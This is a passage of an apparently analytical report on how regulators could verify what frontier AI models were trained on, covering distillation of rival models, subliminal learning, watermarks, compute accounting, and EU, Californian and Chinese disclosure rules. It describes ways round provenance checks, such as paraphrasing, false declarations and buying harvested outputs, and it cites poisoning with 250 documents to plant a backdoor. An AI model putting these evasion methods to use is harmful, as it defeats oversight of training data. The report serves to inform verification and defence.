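A developer with a restricted paper on a virus could ask a model to explain the findings in new words. The explanation would contain the facts, but its hash would differ from the paper's, and a marker hidden in the paper would probably not survive. Membership tests would also lose much of their power, since even changing a paper's format weakened its trace in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues.

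Rewriting training data weakens rules about its sources more than rules about its content. A classifier that recognises virology should also recognise a paraphrased virology paper, unless the rewriting disguises the subject. But the classifier cannot determine whether the facts came from a textbook or a stolen database, and the developer could truthfully say the text was produced in-house.

A regulator could try to control the models that generate synthetic data. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model without a dangerous ability cannot write data that teaches it, so rules that keep the ability out of a model should also keep it out of that model's outputs. They see two gaps in this argument. Developers usually add safety training after pre-training, so an internal version of a model may write what the public version refuses to. Also, a single model not covered by the rules could supply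 dangerous text to developers everywhere.

### Traits that no reader can see

Generated text can also carry information that a reader would not find in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
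2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which never sees the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It sometimes says "cat" far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. If they start from the same weights, training the student to copy the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Rival companies' models usually have different base models, so the effect is a poor explanation for what passes between them. It is more relevant to a developer who uses one version of its own model to write data for the next.

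Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than Cloud and colleagues had, but it was fragile. It depended on a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a *d* × *d* table of weights, the addition is the product of two narrow tables containing 2*dr* numbers in total, where *r* is the "rank". With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, that is about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also did not appear in Llama 3.1.

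The text at the start of a conversation mattered just as much. The original Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows the highest rate that student models of a teacher model that favored wolves reached at any rank tested.

| Opening instruction during fine-tuning | Same instruction in the test | Different instruction in the test |
|---|---|---|
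| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% with no instruction |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% | 1.0% with the Qwen instruction |

Frontier developers who train all of a model's weights may therefore face little risk from this effect. The evidence is limited, because Nief and colleagues studied mainly two small models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

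The dataset is hard for a verifier to assess because it contains only numbers, which give a classifier nothing to flag. A tester who opens the conversation with the wrong sentence may also see nothing unusual. The best evidence is the instruction given to the teacher, which is not in the dataset.

### Training on a rival's model

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. Commercial services do not reveal enough of these probabilities, so developers who distil a rival's model train on the text it returns. American companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models, though distillation itself is not illegal.

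The most detailed public accounts of distillation by rivals come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including a much larger one by Alibaba.

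| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordination of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May–July 2026 | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

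Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI has made similar accusations, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs, as Just Security reports.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5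 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither had been released by then.

Chinese researchers have described some distillation themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

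Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July 2026, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. When the White House accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale" distillation in the spring, the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Prominent US developers are also building products on Chinese models with published weights, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

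### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Interconnects, responding to Anthropic's February figures, also doubts that distillation is crucial. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. The other two campaigns were larger and, at 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange, would have yielded 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. But using another model's outputs well is a research problem, and some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse.

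The essay appeared before Anthropic disclosed the Alibaba campaign, which was about nine times as large as the three earlier ones together. Under the same assumption about length, that campaign would have yielded 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens, up to a quarter of the amount used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. Alibaba may have discarded much of this text, and the real exchanges may have been shorter. Even so, the volume makes it hard to dismiss the harvesting as an experiment. Only a comparison between the same model trained with and without the harvested text could show whether it was decisive, and the Chinese developers are the ones in a position to make that comparison.

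Distillation also makes it harder to infer a model's abilities from the contents of its training data. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges collected to train it contain little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. A model that already knows some virology from its pre-training could become better at applying it after training on another model's solutions to coding problems. An inspector who searched those solutions for virology would find nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but its finding fits the evidence that general skill is harder to filter out than specialised knowledge.

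### Data made during reinforcement learning

Even an honest developer would have trouble applying the scheme of Choi and colleagues to reinforcement learning. The scheme derives the random seed from the finished dataset. In reinforcement learning, that dataset includes the model's answers, which depend on its current weights and therefore on the seed. The developer would need the seed to produce the answers that the seed is computed from.

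The scheme's protection against forgery also fails for reinforcement learning. Fixing the data in advance stops a developer from constructing examples that push known weights in a chosen direction. But reinforcement learning normally uses data written after the weights are known, so a verifier can't treat such data as suspicious.

Before the run, a verifier could instead ask the developer to commit to the problems, the program that generates answers, the scoring method and the random numbers to be used. During the run, the developer would hash each batch of answers as the model produced it. Liu and Sharma's step-by-step record would suit this better than a scheme that needs the whole dataset at the start.

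It would be difficult to check such a record by generating the answers again, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and the rest of the answer may then differ. It would be easier to run the recorded answer through the right checkpoint and see how likely the model was to write it. This should expose long passages from a different model, because the checkpoint would give many of their tokens a low probability. The check would not reveal answers the developer generated and threw away, so the record would have to include those too.

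The scores matter as much as the answers, since they determine which behaviour the training strengthens. Anthropic's February report describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, in effect as the scoring system for reinforcement learning. Interconnects considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek did this during a live run, because DeepSeek spread its access over so many accounts. If a developer did use a rival's model to score a live run, every word in the training data could come from the developer's own model while the rival's scores shaped the result. Developers can also use a rival's model to write the problems. A record of reinforcement learning therefore has to name the source of both the problems and the scores, because a list of the training text alone would miss them.

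### Declaring how the data was made

The most direct way to handle synthetic data is to require a record of its origin, as for any other data. For each generated dataset, the developer would declare the model that generated it, the program that ran the model, the instructions, and any documents given to the model. The documents would include the virus paper that was rewritten, and the instructions would include the prompt telling the teacher model to love cats.

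If the developer still has the generating model, a verifier can test part of this declaration. It can take a random sample of the generated texts, rerun the declared program with the same random numbers, and compare the results. Where rounding makes an exact match impossible, the verifier can check how likely the declared model was to produce the recorded text. But these tests show only that the model could have produced the text from the declared inputs. A developer could rewrite a forbidden document by another method and then search for an innocent-looking instruction that could plausibly have produced the result. This would be harder if the developer committed to the instructions before generating the text.

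The model that generates synthetic data has training data of its own, so a complete record has to include that data too. In the Shanghai example, a complete history of the 10,750 training examples would include the data used to train o1, GPT-4o mini and the original Qwen model. OpenAI owns the first two and would have no obligation to open its records to a Chinese university's inspectors. In practice, a verifier would have to accept some model as a source without tracing its training data, much as it might accept a published dataset.

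False declarations remain the biggest problem. A developer that has broken a rival's terms of use can say that its own model wrote the text. A verifier needs evidence in the text, in the trained model, or on the rival's computers to contradict that claim.

### Watermarks and tests of the student

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's owner adds to its outputs. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, differently at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text would contain about 500 in every 1,000, and the probability of finding 600 or more by chance is about 1 in 7 billion.

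This could identify watermarked text in a dataset that a verifier is allowed to read. A verifier with only the student model would have to rely on the student picking up some of the same preference. If the student picks from the right half 51% of the time, the verifier would need around 100,000 tokens of its output to be as confident as in the first example. To guard against a coincidental preference, the owner could pick its key at random from 1,000 candidates and test the student against all of them. As with the markers that publishers plant in their documents, the real key would rank first by chance only once in 1,000 cases.

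Watermarks are more useful for protecting a provider than for helping a regulator, because the provider has a reason to add them. A developer that wants to hide what its own model wrote would leave the watermark out, and users of a model with published weights can generate text without it. Paraphrasing the text with another model would also weaken or remove the watermark.

Tests that compare two models' weights do not help here, because a student can have a different base model from its teacher. If the provider kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, a membership test on those answers may be a good alternative. Such a test needs a fair comparison group, which Zhang and colleagues found missing for most documents. The provider can create one by asking its model the same questions again, because its model's answers are partly random and it might equally well have sent the new ones.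 If a suspect model repeatedly gives a higher probability to the answers the provider actually sent than to the alternatives, it or its developer has probably seen those answers.

With 99 alternatives for a question, the real answer would rank first by chance 1 time in 100, and the provider could combine the results from thousands of questions. The provider would need the exact version of its model, the original settings, and the suspect model's probabilities, which are available if the developer has published the weights. Heavy editing of the harvested answers would weaken the test. A positive result would not prove that the developer harvested the answers itself, since it might have bought them or found them online.

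### Logs at the model provider

A provider's logs are valuable because the accused developer does not control them. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and information from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also watched MiniMax's campaign in progress and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

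Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Hashes of all 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would take up less than 5 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, and the full text would take up roughly 6–15 terabytes if Interconnects' estimate of length applies. The hashes would show that the provider had not altered its logs later, but matching them against a dataset would find only answers that the developer had left unchanged.

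Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed conversations with their own users into Claude, including the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. If a government required providers to keep everything, they would have to keep this information too.

Providers can also identify an account from logs more easily than the organisation behind it. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting with ordinary customers' requests. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer can avoid contact with the provider by buying saved conversations from resellers, which Martindale describes as much harder to stop than direct harvesting. The provider's log would then show an ordinary user asking ordinary questions. When developers generate data with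 their own models or with published weights, no outside provider has a log.

Logs help providers block harvesting. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90–99%. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as such defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Cutting the 151 million exchanges in the earlier campaigns by 90–99% would still leave 1.5–15 million, and the upper figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Providers also can't measure harvesting that they fail to detect.

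The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

### Counting the compute used for generation

Generating text uses chips, so compute accounting might reveal synthetic data that nobody declared. Writing a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on one, because the model makes a prediction but does not work out how to adjust its weights:

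operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 2 × 10^23, operations to generate a trillion tokens. This is about 0.5% of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts and shows how long each would take on the Llama 3 cluster at 40% utilisation.

| Text generated | Operations | Share of the Llama 3.1 run | Time |
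|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 0.0005% | 31 seconds |
| 20 billion tokens, the size of an Olmo 3 fine-tuning set | 4 × 10^21 | 0.01% | 10 minutes |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 | 0.5% | 8.5 hours |
| 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3.1 trained on | 3.1 × 10^24 | 8% | 5.6 days |

Only the last of these would stand out clearly. Meta's chips varied in speed by 1–2% over the day, so only very precise accounting would reveal the generation of a trillion tokens. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when training. At 10% utilisation, the trillion tokens would take 34 hours, about 2% of the 68 days, which is within the uncertainty about how efficiently a developer uses its chips. The developer could also generate the tokens elsewhere. At 10% utilisation, 512 H100s would need about 46 days, and a search for data centres with thousands of chips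 could miss a cluster of that size.

Methods that discard most of their output are easier to detect because they use more compute. Interconnects notes that developers often generate many tokens to get a few good ones. If a developer kept one token in 20, producing a trillion tokens of finished data would take about 10% as much compute as the Llama run. But a verifier could not count on developers using such methods, since a simple paraphrase needs no discarded drafts. Paraphrasing does require the model to read the original, which roughly doubles the compute, but rewriting a billion tokens would still take the Llama cluster only about a minute.

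When a developer distils a rival's model, the rival's chips generate the outputs. Inspectors who metered every chip Alibaba owned would see none of the compute used to write the 151 million exchanges. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for developers short of chips, and says that getting access to a banned service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Purchases of model outputs could in principle count towards a compute limit, but the provider would have to report the sales and know who the buyer was.

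Compute monitoring is more useful for reinforcement learning, because the model in training has to produce its own answers. A developer can use a rival's model to write problems or suggest solutions, but not to replace those answers. According to Interconnects, generating them accounts for most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. By the two formulas, writing a token would take 25% of the operations and training on it once would take 75%. Generation can therefore take most of the chip time only if the chips run at less than a third of their training efficiency while generating, or if they produce many answers that the developer does not train on. Both conditions make the accounting less exact, but they also make a large run harder to hide. Interconnects therefore expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation.

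## Laws that make developers publish what they trained on

The records that would help a verifier most, such as hashed datasets and the instructions used to generate synthetic data, exist only if developers agree to keep them. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some account of their training data, but legislators wrote both laws mainly for copyright holders and consumers, and developers describe the data in their own words.

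### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty has applied to new models, including those with openly published weights, since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must fill in, which covers all stages of training.

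| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| All data together | Size of each type (text, images, audio, video) within one of three bands, and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Names of the "large" ones and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names only if their use is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
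| Scraped websites | Crawler names, collection period, kinds of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, so at most 33 datasets of each type can qualify. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name any dataset below 300 billion tokens. All of English Wikipedia, at a few billion tokens, is far below that threshold. The biology text used for fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* was about a thousandth of the threshold.

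The size bands are just as coarse. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens and Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion both fall in the top band, so the reported band is almost useless for checking token counts against chip-hours. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets.

The form also has a section on removing illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material. It has no field for text that is legal but dangerous, so a developer that removed all its virology papers and one that kept them could give identical answers.

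Regulators can get more information than the public can. Under Annex XI of the Act, providers must keep a technical file that describes where the data came from, how they obtained, selected and filtered it, how many data points it contains, and how much compute they used for training. A regulator could at least check whether the amount of data is consistent with the compute. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has had the power to demand documentation since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*.

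The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A provider that breaks the summary rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office will check only whether the provider has filled in the form properly, not whether a particular work was in the training data.

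### What developers have published

For the first year, the largest developers published almost nothing. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft answered that document's question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

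OpenAI's first summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) show roughly how specific frontier developers' summaries are.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
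| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
| Source of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Kinds of model, and unreleased Anthropic models |

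Neither company lists any websites, although the template calls for a list that could run to thousands. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Most providers also left out which version of Common Crawl they had used. The archive changes with every new crawl, so without the version nobody can look up which pages a developer started from.

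OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about synthetic data, naming three of the models that wrote it, but is less clear about licensing. The template has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the provider has licensed data from rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it, while Anthropic answered "yes". Anthropic also disclosed that some of its data came from physical texts it had acquired, which outsiders could not have learned from a list of websites.

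The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades summaries on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can act on it). By early December 2026, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries it had found and another 46 models that seemed to need one.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
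| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The high grades for Apertus show that a developer can fill in the form well, though this is easier for a project that wants to be open and has few commercial secrets. The count of missing summaries is preliminary, and one summary may cover several models. The evaluators scored the documents without access to the training data, so a well-written false summary could earn an A.

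Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models. They tended to do poorly on how they acquired data and what it contained, as they had in 2023 and 2024. The index came out before the large developers' European summaries, so it doesn't measure the law's effect. Some of its questions also require little detail. For example, one covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data, and the answer recorded in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists five: crawling, the company's own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic data.

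### California's AB 2013

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the state's public, whatever the size of the company, and reaches back to systems released since 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website:

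1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data
5. whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
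9. any cleaning or processing, and the reasons for it
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

As written, some of these items go further than the European form. Item 9 could cover the removal of dangerous material, and item 11 has no European equivalent. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and that is what developers have published. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data. xAI's is similar. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first postings by OpenAI and Anthropic fell well short of detailing particular datasets.

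The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. The disclosure law also exempts national security, military and defence systems that only a federal body can use, which are among the systems a rival government would most want to know about.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law is unconstitutional for three reasons: forcing it to reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation; forcing it to describe how it builds its chatbot,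 Grok, would compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts; and the law is too vague for a developer to know how much it must disclose.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, for which the First Amendment allows more regulation, and that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The state adds that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

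The courts have not yet decided the case. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. The judge later paused the case while xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

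At that hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question matters because the law requires a summary "including, but not limited to" the twelve topics (court's description, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

California's best argument for its law is that it asks only for generalities. This is a problem for verification, because a state that required dataset-level detail could not make the same argument. A confidential file for a regulator would avoid much of the trade secret problem, because competitors would not see it. A commitment in the form of a published hash would also avoid much of it, but neither law requires one.

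### What a verifier could use

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, compares these laws to nutrition labels and finds that they often fall short of their aims. Training summaries are harder to verify than nutrition labels, because an inspector can buy the food and test it, but someone who reads a training summary doesn't have the data needed to check it.

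Some answers are still specific enough to be proved wrong. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. A verifier with the weights of both models could test that claim using the methods of Zhu and colleagues. A declared cut-off date is easier to test. If a model with no search tool reliably answers questions about events after that date correctly, the date is wrong. Failing to answer them would not confirm the date.

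Crawler names and dates can be compared with websites' visitor logs, which the developer does not control. If a site's logs showed ClaudeBot copying its pages in 2023, Anthropic would have to explain why its summary gives March 2024 as the start of collection. It might have a good answer, since a crawler's visit does not prove that the pages ended up in the training data. A full list of domains would make such comparisons possible for far more sites, which is one reason its absence matters. Developers may have some excuse for omitting it, because the scope of the 10% rule has caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

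Comparing disclosures made under different laws can also reveal discrepancies. In Europe, OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded. In California, it says it began collecting data around 2018. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older material that someone else had gathered, but a regulator with both documents could ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

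The synthetic data field may be the most useful one for tracing where a model's abilities came from. A developer that had distilled Claude would have to name Claude or give the AI Office a false answer. But the field covers data created by the provider or on its behalf, so saved conversations bought from a reseller could count as a private dataset, which needs only a general description. The field also refers to the outputs of "another AI model", so it seems to leave out answers that a model writes for itself during reinforcement learning.

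Even when developers honestly name the models that generated their synthetic data, readers soon can't trace the data further because summaries for some of those models can't be found. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 as a source of Astra's synthetic data, but the AI Accountability Lab has found a summary for only one of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, and lists the summaries for Sol and Terra as missing.

The AI Accountability Lab keeps copies of the summaries it finds, so a false summary would leave evidence, much as a false signed record would. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise lies, but also a reason to be vague, because a phrase like "a broad range of publicly accessible online material" is too general to be proved false.

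Both laws apply only when a developer offers a model to the public. A company can train a model for its own use, or to generate training data for another model, without publishing a summary of the data it used. The laws also don't require a separate account of the experiments and other work that take up most of a frontier developer's research compute.

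## Regulators and courts that have examined training data

Readers of a public summary have to take the developer's word for what is in its data, but some outsiders have been able to go further. China has numerical tests for the data used to train its chatbots, and US judges have made developers open their datasets to plaintiffs.

### China's sampling tests

A company in China must register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. In February 2024 the government's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued requirements for such services (available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*). Providers assess themselves against these requirements and submit the results when they register. A later national standard, the Standardization Administration of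 China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

The standard lists 31 risks, and 29 of them define what it calls "illegal and unhealthy information" in training data. These include calls to overthrow the socialist system, terrorism, pornography, discrimination and breaches of copyright. A developer must sample each source, which can be a website, a supplier or a public dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not use that source. The developer must also filter all the data before training. The standard also sets out how an assessor should check the work.

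| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Content, scanned with keywords or classifiers | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Records of the 5% tests | 10% of records | No source above 5% used |
| Origin of data the developer collected itself | 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |
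| Permission to collect that data | 100 items | None that the owner had forbidden others to collect |
| Purchased data | 10% of transactions | A contract, the supplier's assurances and evidence, and a record that the developer reviewed them |

The human check requires little labor and works as intended. Reading 4,000 texts at a minute each takes 67 hours. A dataset passes if the sample contains 160 or fewer unacceptable texts. If 5% of the dataset were unacceptable, the sample would contain about 200 such texts, and the dataset would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of passing.

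But a collection of 10 billion documents could contain 200 million unacceptable ones and still meet even the stricter 98% pass mark. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If the collection contained that many, an automated scan of a tenth of it would almost certainly include some of them, and 25 on average, but these would make no visible difference to a pass rate calculated over a billion documents.

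The tests also cover different dangers from the ones that worry most proponents of frontier data governance. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on a 2024 draft, concludes that the standard is mainly about political censorship. The February 2024 requirements included an instruction for developers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but the draft dropped it. The final list of risks doesn't mention these dangers either, although its broad entries on national security and illegal content might cover some cases.

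A companion standard would be more useful for tracing where data came from. Developers must label every sample with its source, such as a web address, a dataset name or an organisation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. Fine-tuning samples written by generative AI need extra labels about how they were made. The standard has applied since November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. As written, it is far more detailed than the European form.

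Developers do most of the checking themselves. Bit Wise reports that they may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but that essentially none had. The draft required them to submit three documents (their data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions), so officials did not receive the training data. Officials did test the models before release, and provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the standard required. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing sources were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it.

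These accounts predate the final standard, so practice may have changed. A 2024 draft of the companion standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), was also meant to guide developers in evaluating their own data. CSET writes in a note on its translation of the main standard that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. China has the most precise published tests of what training data contains, but there is little evidence that anyone outside the companies applies them.

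### Searching OpenAI's data

American courts have no such numerical tests, but they can force a company to disclose internal records. In a US civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. A judge can penalise a company that withholds evidence.

OpenAI has faced this process in California, where a group of authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman sued, and in New York, where the Authors Guild and The New York Times sued in late 2023. In April 2025, the courts combined a dozen similar cases in New York under Judge Sidney Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

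The California authors got access first. In autumn 2024, OpenAI agreed to let their representatives view training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. Futurism reports that OpenAI had never shown its training data to an outside party. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge, who handles procedural disputes, adopted the arrangement. In New York, OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search for their articles. Austin (2024) reports that the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours on this search in November alone.

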